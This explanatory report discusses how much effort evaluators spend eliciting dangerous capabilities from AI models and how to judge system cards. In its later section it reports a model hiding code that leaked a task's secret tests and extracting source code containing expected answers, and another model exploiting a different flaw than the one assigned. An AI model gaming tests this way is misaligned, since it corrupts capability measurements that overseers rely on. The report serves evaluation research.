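The development tasks also have to resemble the final test. In METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), the researchers improved their scaffold on one set of tasks and measured general autonomy on 83 others. They did less elicitation for their AI research tests because they had no separate development set for them, and improvements on the general set hadn't carried over well to AI research before. A budget for a hacking test should therefore include enough money to write or buy two sets of hacking tasks, one for development and one for the final test.

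### UK AISI's protocol

UK AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist of good practice that its Science of Evaluations team developed over two months. Before an experiment, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They also allow for differences between the tasks they tune on and the tasks they test on, and keep test material out of the tuning. For the elicitation itself, the checklist covers prompts, scaffolds, tools and fixes for egregious failures. The last item overlaps with METR's advice on spurious failures.

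The baseline shows how much each technique added, so evaluators can judge whether it was worth the cost. A pilot on a few tasks can expose a broken tool before the team pays for hundreds of runs. UK AISI also has researchers report failed techniques in a standard format so that other teams don't pay to retry them. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that will change with experience.

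Later work by UK AISI could reduce the work of reading failed runs. Its evaluations generate thousands of transcripts, and its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) reports preliminary results from analysing them. In June 2026, UK AISI released an Engineering Playbook and made parts of its evaluation software public. These releases give other evaluators more tools, but they aren't a new version of the elicitation protocol.

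### When evaluators run out of time

METR had days rather than a month to test OpenAI's first reasoning models. According to OpenAI (2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. Its work ended on 9 September, which gave it 14, 12 and 6 days with the three models.

With METR's basic scaffold, the models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and o1-preview scored below existing public models. But they seemed better than those public models at planning and giving advice. METR adapted the scaffold so that the tested models could advise other models, and the resulting agents did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did with the basic scaffold.

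METR reported that the two models did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A little work on the scaffold had raised scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR thought only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits.

The same problem came up when METR tested an earlier checkpoint of the full o1 model. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that METR used a tailored scaffold that chose among six options at each step, and that the agent performed about as well as people who had two hours per task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including incorrect tool use. METR also lacked information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI could have supplied this with little effort, and it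 might have saved days of trial and error.

With so many spurious failures left, METR hadn't reached the stopping point in its own guidelines. An evaluator in that position can ask for more time or count the spurious failures as successes. If a model failed half its tasks and 70% of those failures were spurious, counting them as successes would raise its score from 50% to 85%. That is probably too high, but it is a more cautious basis for a decision than 50%.

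Short evaluations continued after o1. METR spent about one working day on elicitation for each of a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models. It expected nearly all of them to gain little from more tokens, but thought a different scaffold might do much better. The token budget was therefore probably large enough, but the elicitation work may have needed more staff time.

DeepSeek-V3, which also got less elicitation than other models, is a closer parallel to the halfway checkpoint. It kept repeating failed actions in a way that sometimes reminded METR of a base model. Replacing an earlier scaffold with a more complicated one raised its performance significantly. In one part of its report, METR speculated that much more elicitation, such as fine-tuning the model to act as an agent, wouldn't change the results significantly. In another, it speculated that basic post-training of this kind could make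 the model a much better agent. METR hadn't tried the training, so it had no measurement to show which was right.

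## Allowing for gains that come after the test

After evaluators accept a score, other people can keep improving the model. They may try techniques the evaluators skipped, spend more on each attempt, or use methods researchers publish later. A developer that wants to allow for this has to estimate how fast a fixed model improves and turn that rate into a margin. As part of SaferAI's work on risk assessment, Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate how much a model with stolen or published weights would gain from enhancements invented after its release.

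### Why the gains don't multiply

Suppose the evaluators of the halfway checkpoint fine-tune it on coding puzzles, a gain equivalent to multiplying training compute by 22, and add a verifier, equivalent to multiplying it by 26. The product of the two gains is 572. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is much lower than the product when both techniques help with the same task, since multiplying even several typical gains produces an enormous number. The gains can overlap because a verifier helps by rejecting wrong answers, and a well-tuned model produces fewer of them.

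Costs, however, can multiply. Applying the verifier to complete LATS runs would take about 33,600 times the usual compute (200 × 168), so a $500 run of the hacking test would cost almost $17 million. Lifland and colleagues meant to count only combinations that an actor could afford, and set a limit of 100 times the usual compute per answer. Each technique exceeds that limit on its own, but the estimate includes both.

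Few researchers have measured techniques both separately and together, and the results are mixed. On GSM8K, voting alone gave a gain of about 1.7 in one set of models, but only 1.2 when added to Minerva's fine-tuning. On HotpotQA, Lifland and colleagues estimated gains of 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and about 1,850 for the two together, which is more than the product of the separate gains (1,600). They weren't sure they had interpreted the published scores correctly.

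### The combination formula

Lifland and colleagues combined the gains in two stages. Within each kind of enhancement, they multiplied the gains together after raising each new technique's gain to an exponent that reflects how much it adds to the earlier ones. An exponent of 1 counts the full gain, and 0 means the technique adds nothing. For prompting, they started with a gain of 26 from solved examples. They estimated a gain of 3 from step-by-step reasoning and gave it an exponent of 0.5, so the combined gain was 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45. Toolformer got an exponent of 0.3 because its tools overlap with the earlier web browser.

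These exponents and many of the gains are subjective. The calculation is for an "average task", so Lifland and colleagues reduced the figures for techniques that help with only some kinds of work. For example, they estimated that fine-tuning to use a browser gave a gain of 20 on question answering, but counted it as 8.

In the second stage, they sorted the five kinds from the largest total to the smallest, called them C₀ to C₄, and combined them with a constant M:

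total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

With M set to 0.6, each kind of enhancement counts for less than the one before it, and the total gain is never below the largest gain from any single kind.

| Kind | Total within the kind | Exponent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Choosing among solutions | 161 | 0.6 | 21.1 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
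| Tools | 16 | 0.1296 | 1.4 |

Multiplying the contributions gives about 45,000. Plain multiplication of the five totals would give roughly 860 million.

The formula gives tools very little weight because they come last in the ranking, although a hacking agent can't do anything without a command line. The total for better data is also hard to reconstruct, because it rises from 30 to 134 at a technique with an exponent of zero, which should have left it unchanged. Without that jump, the total for better data would be about 38 and the combined gain about 19,000.

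For the checkpoint's two techniques, the formula gives 26 × 22^0.6, or about 166, while plain multiplication gives 572. On a test where each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, those are gains of 22 and 28 points. With all five kinds, the gains would be 47 and 89 points, so the choice of exponent matters less for a short list of techniques than for a long one.

### How fast the gains have grown

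Each technique has a release date, so Lifland and colleagues could calculate the combined gain at successive dates and fit a line. The gain rose by about one factor of ten a year. Comparing just two dates gives almost the same rate. The combined gain was 26 in May 2020, when it included only solved examples, and about 45,000 in October 2023, an average increase of 0.95 factors of ten a year.

They repeated the fit with other values of M. The combined gains in the table come from applying the formula to the same five totals.

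| M | Combined gain | Growth in factors of ten a year | Growth as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 4 a year |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 0.8 | 6 a year |
| 0.6 | 45,000 | 1 | 10 a year |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 | 40 a year |

The combined gain varies by a factor of 2,000 across these rows, but its annual growth in orders of magnitude varies less than threefold. An allowance depends on that growth, so it is less sensitive to M than the combined gain is.

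Lifland and colleagues list reasons the trend could be too high or too low. Newer enhancements tend to use more compute, so part of the growth comes from the extra compute, and the exponents are probably too high if compute stays fixed. But the survey must also have missed many enhancements. They expect these errors to roughly cancel out. They warn that the data are insufficient for a good forecast and ask readers not to take the rate too seriously.

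A larger problem is that the trend doesn't follow one model. Researchers keep designing techniques for newer and bigger models, which can hide diminishing returns on an old one. The gains on one model may also have a ceiling. Lifland and colleagues think post-training enhancements could practically never make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. Davidson and colleagues suggest that voting and picking the highest-rated answer may be one-time gains, whereas tools, fine-tuning data, prompts and agent designs could keep getting better.

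### What later measurements show

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check on this growth rate in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used scores from about 7,000 models released from 2022 onwards. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only about 2% of post-trained models would beat, then checked whether more of the next period's models beat it. On four of the six benchmarks, which tested knowledge and reasoning, this score stayed fairly stable between periods up to March 2025, but on difficult maths it kept rising.

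If post-training had been gaining a factor of ten a year on every kind of task, all six boundaries should have moved. But the benchmarks were ordinary question sets, so the result is only weak evidence about agents. The comparison also includes new base models with the same compute, so better pretraining could explain part of the rise in maths.

The effect of scaffolds has been easier to isolate. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one unchanged model with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a scaffold for programming. The model attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice with each release. The success rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant upward trend, while the latest releases used over 70% more tokens than the earliest. An attacker could pick the best release, but that was one of the earliest, which scored 39%. However,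 the developers of Qwen Code were building a product, and someone trying to raise one dangerous capability might do better.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a similar result for four versions of Claude Code running the same DeepSeek model. Scores ranged from 68.4% to 69.8% on one programming benchmark and from 87.3% to 88.4% on a set of command-line tasks.

A deliberate improvement can still add a few points. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) introduces a workflow that gives an agent information about a project's past changes. Adding it to an existing scaffold raised the average score of six models on SWE-bench Verified from 69.2% to 72.9%. Five models gained 2.8 to 3.6 points, and the sixth gained 6.2. The researchers were testing their own method, so the results may be somewhat favourable.

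The biggest gains came when the starting scaffold was poor. According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), no system could fix more than about 2% of the bugs in the original SWE-bench when it appeared in October 2023. A scaffold with suitable commands for searching, editing and testing code raised this to 12.5% with the same model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified with a minimal scaffold and 63.2% with a fuller one. Some models depend on the scaffold much less than others. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 7.5 points for Inkling.

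Evaluators can capture much of the gain from better scaffolds during the test by trying several good ones. Gains from new training methods are harder to anticipate. Epoch AI's estimate of about 9 for the reasoning training behind o1 implies that one change of method gave OpenAI almost a factor of ten over GPT-4o, and both models came out in 2024. A factor of ten a year is therefore a reasonable starting allowance for a model that other people can fine-tune. It is probably too high for prompts and scaffolds around a model that evaluators have already elicited well.

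The base model also limits what later work can add. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that automatically revises an agent's scaffold based on its failures. On SWE-bench Verified with a strong model, the most productive kinds of revision fixed 39% to 48% of the tasks they were expected to fix, compared with only about 5% for every kind with a 9-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the finished model could gain more from future scaffolds than the halfway checkpoint could.

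A better scaffold can help an attacker by lowering costs, even if the score at the evaluators' budget doesn't change. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds on a public leaderboard for agents. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one for about a hundredth of the cost. An attacker could then afford between six and seven more doublings of the token limit for the same money. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues caution that the leaderboard has too little data over time to show how quickly scaffolds have improved.

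A developer could fill part of that gap with its own older models. Suppose last year's model scored 22% on the hacking test at launch, with the best elicitation then available, and scores 27% with today's methods and the same spending. That is a gain of 5 points in a year, measured on the hacking test itself, so the developer doesn't need to convert it into training compute. One model gives only one data point, but the developer can add another each year.

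### From a growth rate to an allowance

A straight-line estimate of the allowance is:

allowance = points per tenfold increase in compute × factors of ten gained per year × years

Suppose a model scores 30% on a hacking test with a threshold of 50%, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. If post-training enhancements add the equivalent of one tenfold increase a year, a developer that will test again in six months needs to allow for a gain of 5 points, which gives a projected score of 35%. If the developer publishes the weights and wants to cover the next two years, it needs to allow for 20 points, which brings the projected score to the threshold.

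| Growth in factors of ten a year | Allowance for six months | Allowance for two years | Time until the model reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | 10 points | 4 years |
| 1 | 5 points | 20 points | 2 years |
| 2 | 10 points | 40 points | 1 year |

The six-month decision is the same in every row, because even the fastest growth gives a projected score of only 40%. The decision about open release depends on the growth rate, with projected scores between 40% and 70%. The range of growth rates in Lifland and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, from 0.6 to 1.6, would give scores of 42% to 62%, which is still too wide a range to settle the open-release decision.

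The slope of 10 points is also only a local estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that the best post-trained scores follow an S-shaped curve, with smaller gains near the bottom and top. Suppose the invented test follows such a curve, with the same slope at 30%. If scores can eventually reach 100%, two factors of ten raise the model to about 53%. If scores level off at 60%, perhaps because some tasks are faulty, they raise it to only about 47%. A developer this close to the threshold can't rely on a straight-line estimate.

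Chance also affects the measured score. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, which is larger than the six-month allowance. A cautious developer would start from 39% and project 44%. Running more tasks would narrow the margin but wouldn't reduce the allowance for new techniques.

For the halfway checkpoint, the developer also has to allow for the gains from its own planned training, which a growth rate for outside improvements doesn't include. Finishing the run doubles the compute, which adds about 3 points on this test, and the full post-training may add much more. If the developer will test the finished model before anyone uses it, the checkpoint's allowance only has to cover gains up to that test.

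### Counting the same gain twice

A score that already includes an enhancement shouldn't get an allowance for it too. Outsiders can get some gains by spending more money, without inventing anything, such as the 8% of cyber tasks that agents in UK AISI's tests solved only after 10 million tokens. Suppose evaluators stop at 10 million tokens, measure 22%, and add 13 points (8 for higher token limits and 5 for new techniques) to project 35%. If they then find the money to run the test at 50 million tokens and the score rises to 30%, the allowance falls to 5 points and the projection stays at 35%. If they kept the original 13 points, they would project 43% and count the gain from extra tokens twice.

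Projecting from the wrong date can cause the same error. Suppose the developer finished pretraining a year before the test, and the evaluators used the best techniques available on the test date. Projecting two years beyond the test adds 20 points. Someone who projects from the end of pretraining would add 30 points and wrongly conclude that the model will be well over the threshold. The measured 30% already reflects the first year's progress, so the extra 10 points count that progress twice.

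Using a combined total instead of a growth rate makes the mistake much larger. The 45,000 figure measures gains over a model with no enhancements, not even instruction tuning or step-by-step reasoning. On the invented test it is worth 47 points, and adding those to a fully elicited score of 30% would give 77%.

Evaluators can avoid these errors by keeping a dated list of the techniques and token limits used to get the score, and including in the allowance only gains from what is not on the list. If they applied a technique poorly, the allowance should still include part of its gain.

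### Three ways to express the allowance

The developer can lower the threshold, project the score, or bring the next test forward.

| Method | Test again in six months | Publish the weights and cover two years |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | Act at 45% instead of 50% | Act at 30% |
| Project the score | Compare 35% with 50% | Compare 50% with 50% |
| Test again sooner | Retest before growth could use up the 20-point margin | No help, because the developer can't recall the weights |

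Taking 5 points off the threshold leads to the same decision as adding 5 points to the score. The practical difference is that the developer can commit to a lower threshold publicly before testing begins, so outsiders can check whether a score crossed it. But a single lower threshold will be too strict for some models and too lenient for others if their access or retest dates differ.

A projected score can account for those differences, and it makes each assumption explicit, so a reviewer can replace the growth rate and repeat the calculation. But a developer may choose the growth rate after seeing the result, and could pick one that keeps the projected score below the threshold. If a model scores 44%, growth of one factor of ten a year puts it at 49% in six months, while growth of 1.2 factors of ten a year puts it at the threshold. Fixing the rate before the test would prevent this.

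Evaluators can also build the margin into the scoring. Anthropic's first policy counted a task as passed at a 10% success rate, and a model that passed half the tasks met the evaluation threshold. Davidson and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also lower the number of tasks a model must pass. But nobody can tell how many months of progress such a margin covers until someone measures how enhancements change the success rate on each task.

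Retesting earlier replaces part of the forecast with a measurement. To set the interval, the developer can divide the distance to the threshold by a pessimistic rate of growth. A model at 30% has 20 points left and would take 12 months to reach the threshold at two factors of ten a year, so a six-month interval is safe. A model at 44% has only 6 points left and could reach it in less than four months. The developer needs enough staff to run the extra test on time, and enough margin to cover the weeks between a bad result and new safeguards.

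### How monitoring changes the allowance

Davidson and colleagues argue that a developer needs a smaller allowance if it monitors use and can restrict features or access, because the allowance then has to cover only the time between when a new technique appears and when the developer responds effectively.

Suppose the developer needs a month to notice the technique, a month to test the model with it, and two weeks to restrict access. At a rate of one factor of ten a year, the hypothetical model would gain about 2 points in those two and a half months, compared with 5 points over six months.

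That figure assumes steady progress. A new method worth a factor of ten would add 10 points at once. The model at 30% would stay below the threshold, but one at 42% would cross it before the developer could react. A developer that relies on monitoring should therefore leave room for at least one large jump, however quickly it can respond. In this example, that means a measured score below 40%.

Monitoring also has to detect the misuse. An attacker might divide the work among several accounts so that no single conversation looks dangerous, or use an unpublished technique. Closing an account doesn't take back instructions the model has already given. The case for a smaller allowance is therefore stronger when an attack needs many steps over several weeks than when one good answer would be enough.

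None of this works once someone steals the weights, and the developer may not know about the theft. The allowance has to cover the whole period in which the stolen model could still be dangerous. A low chance of theft reduces the overall risk, but it doesn't change how much a thief could improve the model.

A smaller figure might be justified because the thief may lack the developer's scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues think that a developer could train a model and scaffold to work together so closely that a thief who stole only one wouldn't get the full performance. The developer could also make the scaffold depend on tools that a thief can't reach. But they note that the scaffold behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March, and a thief could build or download another. Evaluators should test with the developer's own scaffold unless they can show that a thief couldn't obtain or match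 it.

With an open release, the developer can still follow public research and the fine-tuned versions that people share, which may give governments and possible targets some warning. But this doesn't justify a smaller allowance, because the developer can't withdraw the model.

Two years may be too short, since people can keep the weights indefinitely. The growth won't continue forever, though, and the *HarnessX* result suggests it may stop early for small models. The period can also end once other freely available models are more capable, because improving the old one then adds little to what attackers can do. A developer that uses two years should give its evidence for that limit.

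On the invented test, a developer wanting to cover two years at the doubled growth rate could publish the weights only if the model scored below 10%. At that level, a few lucky successes could decide the result, and a low score could still be due to poor elicitation. The developer would need an easier set of tasks, on which the model scores well above zero, to measure how far the model is from the dangerous level.

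## Judging whether a reported budget was enough

Most people who rely on a dangerous-capability test never see the test. They read an outside evaluator's report or a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and safeguards. They have to judge from a few paragraphs whether the testers tried hard enough.

A developer's claim that its model is safely below a threshold depends heavily on the elicitation budget. A small budget doesn't weaken a finding that the model has crossed the threshold, although a faulty test still could.

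### What to ask

1. Which version of the model did the testers use? A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score badly on questions it could answer, so the tests should include a version that almost never refuses. An early checkpoint may also be weaker than the product.
2. How did they tune it? "Fine-tuned" can mean a hundred demonstrations or a tenth of the original training compute. Light tuning may be enough for a finished model but not for a raw checkpoint.
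3. Which tools did it have, how many tokens could it use, and how many attempts did it get? The scaffold should be at least as good as the one customers get.
4. How many people worked on elicitation, and for how long? A month spent mostly on building the test is a much smaller budget than a month of improving the agent.
5. Was the score still rising when they stopped? An effort curve answers this best, but the gain from the last doubling of tokens is also useful.
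6. What did they add for later gains, and what period does the allowance cover?

A missing answer gives a reader less reason to treat a low score as evidence that the model lacks the capability, though it doesn't prove that the work was poor.

### GPT-6 Astra's system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. Questions about elicitation therefore matter most for the claims that Astra is below Critical in biology and chemistry and below High in self-improvement.

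The card gives the most detail on the cybersecurity tests led by OpenAI's experts. Astra worked in the standard Codex harness at the "Ultra" reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents working on parts of the task). The experts supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a web browser, so the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day. That build of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

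The security company Irregular also tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its test environments had no public internet access. The targets were different too, so the lack of access may not explain the result. Still, someone who read only Irregular's findings could have concluded that Astra was below Critical.

In biology, whether Astra reached the 80% threshold depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as failures and 90% when they counted as successes, a difference equivalent to 16 questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Its method would give about 86% here (38 of the remaining 44).

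For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four design tests and published results for a version that rarely refuses. This version scored lower than the ordinary model on predicting protein function (0.35 against 0.40) and higher on predicting whether viruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42). Both versions scored below the thresholds, which were 0.60 and 0.75 respectively, so the choice of version didn't affect either conclusion. These comparisons don't measure what specialised fine-tuning would add. OpenAI calls its scores a lower bound and says that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could reveal more capability.

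The self-improvement result needs similar care. Astra scored 78% on finding the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, below the threshold for High. Each additional bug solved adds 2.4 points, so if the threshold is close, a better scaffold could raise the score to it by solving a few more.

A perfect score can also mislead. Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

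### When a card relies on an earlier model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its assessment by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed, and finding it no more capable overall. This saves work and can be sound if testers put similar effort into both models. If they used a scaffold that suited Fable 5 better, Opus 5 could look weaker than it is. A reader should check how Anthropic elicited both models and whether the comparison covers the specific danger being assessed, since two models with similar overall ability can differ at hacking.

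The version tested matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A low hacking score for Fable 5.1 might therefore reflect the safeguards, so the Mythos 5.1 result is a better guide to what the underlying model can do.

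Google DeepMind's model cards also refer readers to earlier cards. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for known limitations and acceptable uses. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to evaluating content safety. In July 2026, Google DeepMind said on its safety page that full results were in its safety reports, and the page listed one for Gemini 3 Pro.

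A report may cite an older one to explain a test, but the older report's elicitation budget may be out of date. A token limit that was generous for one model can be too low for its successor, as UK AISI's cyber tests showed. Readers should look for evidence that the testers rechecked the limit for the newer model.

### The same test with three results

In June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scored cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the suite as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

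Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same simple scaffold. In some intermediate submissions, it hid code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR scored attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
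| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It cheats in five attempts, and in the other five it succeeds twice and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluators count cheating as failure, 40% if they leave those attempts out, and 70% if they count cheating as success. If this happens on most of the long tasks, the choice between these rules greatly changes the estimated horizon.

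Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, unless the test is meant to measure skill at finding loopholes, as a hacking test may be. When METR left cheating attempts out, it had no data for several informative long tasks.

A higher token limit wouldn't show which estimate is right. More staff time might help, because evaluators could close the loopholes, reword the instructions and rerun the affected tasks. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators of the halfway checkpoint should keep some of their budget for these fixes, and should report the score under each method if the choice of method could change their decision.

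METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, citing the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR lists the model access it received but gives no token limit, testing time or allowance for later gains, so a reader can't tell how much effort went into elicitation.

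| Report | What it discloses | What a reader should look for or request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Versions that rarely refuse, scores adjusted for refusals, the agent's set-up and running time in expert-led tests, and some scores plotted against tokens | How much tuning and staff time went into the biology and self-improvement tests, and a figure for later gains |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 5 | A comparison with Claude Fable 5 | How testers elicited each model, and whether they used equal effort |
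| Google DeepMind on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Some known limitations, with a reference to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card | Whether testers updated their scaffold and token limits for the new model |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The versions supplied, the scaffold, three ways of scoring, and the terms of its agreement with OpenAI | The token limit, testing time, effort curve and allowance, none of which it gives |

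### What academic papers disclose

People who judge a developer's claims may also turn to academic evaluations, which usually give less information about elicitation. *Frontier Lag*, an audit from May 2026 that was revised in September, began with 112,303 papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026 from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. An automated filter identified 18,574 that tested language models. The auditors compared the models in these papers with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

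In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind the best one. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the median gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Its size is uncertain, since only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave a testing date and the auditors had to estimate most of the others. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large. Those papers may also have been more careful in other ways.

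The audit's findings on elicitation don't depend on these dates. Among papers about reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. This setting can matter a lot, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The auditors also estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

*Frontier Lag* includes a 13-item checklist for reporting such details, and recommends that journals enforce it and funders require it. The auditors didn't repeat any of the experiments, so they can't say how many results would change with a better model or set-up. But if a paper finds "AI" unable to do a dangerous task and doesn't report the reasoning setting, tools and scaffold, it is weak evidence about a new model.

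### Checking a budget after the event

In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that another team is unlikely to beat their score by much and that their allowance is large enough. Later results can test both claims.

To check the first, a second team gets the same model and tries to raise the score, using the same scoring rules and without tuning on the test tasks. Suppose the first team reported 30% on 100 tasks after four engineer-weeks. If the second team works for another eight weeks and gets 34%, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it gets 48% in one week, the first team missed something important. A failed attempt is reassuring only if the second team was skilled and had enough time.

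In July 2026, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games from 13.3% to 38.3%, using fewer tokens, by keeping the model's private reasoning and compacting its history. The original test had underestimated the model because of its scaffold. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and the games don't test dangerous capabilities, but the example shows that a simple change can reveal a large elicitation gap.

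Repeating a test can also expose scoring errors. When OpenAI prepared Astra's card, it found that the public grader it had used for Sol on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, couldn't reliably trace the cause of a crash. This error had capped scores, and evaluators who saw a curve level off at the cap might have thought that more effort wouldn't help.

The second check compares a projection with what the same model can do later. Suppose evaluators measure 30% and add 5 points to cover the next six months. Six months later, they run the unchanged model on the same tasks with the best techniques then available. If it scores 33%, the allowance was large enough. If it scores 41%, the gain was more than twice the allowance, and they should use a higher growth rate for the next model. If there are only 100 tasks, one comparison could still be misleading, so they would need repeated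 attempts or results from several models.

The evaluators have to plan for this comparison by recording their projection before the period starts, keeping the tasks out of training data, and keeping access to the old model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable tasks can run the comparison.

METR has done a related check by comparing a forecast with a later model. It had predicted that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models escaping human control. When METR tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes and judged the improvement to be on trend. The successor had received new training, so this result doesn't show how much someone could have improved GPT-5 itself. The estimate was also imprecise, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

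### Withheld details and confidential review

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra had attacked, the detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because some systems might still have the flaws. It also left its detailed biological threat scenarios out of the card but showed them to selected third parties. Developers also have a commercial reason for secrecy, since describing the training tasks or methods that raised a score could help a rival build a better model.

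Neither reason applies to most of the figures a reader needs. The developer of the halfway checkpoint could disclose that:

- two evaluators spent four weeks on elicitation
- they trained the model on 1,000 demonstrations and used 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning
- they ran five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with a limit of 32 million tokens per attempt
- the last doubling of the limit added 2 points
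- they allowed 5 points for the next six months

An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from this. If the developer considers an exact figure commercially sensitive, it could publish a range.

A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could check the details that aren't made public. Under METR's guidelines, a third party can read the transcripts of the final test and confirm that every failed run has an explanation. The reviewer also checks whether evaluators had a valid reason for not correcting each failure, such as having already tried to fix the same problem on the practice tasks. The public would see the reviewer's conclusion and the size of the budget, but not the prompts or attack methods.

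The value of such a review depends on who controls publication. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore warned that the public shouldn't treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

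A stronger agreement would let the developer remove specific secrets but not the reviewer's verdict on whether the elicitation was adequate. It could also require the reviewer to state how much the developer removed and to name any of the six questions that remain unanswered. Anthropic's requirement for outside review of some redacted reports already covers part of this.
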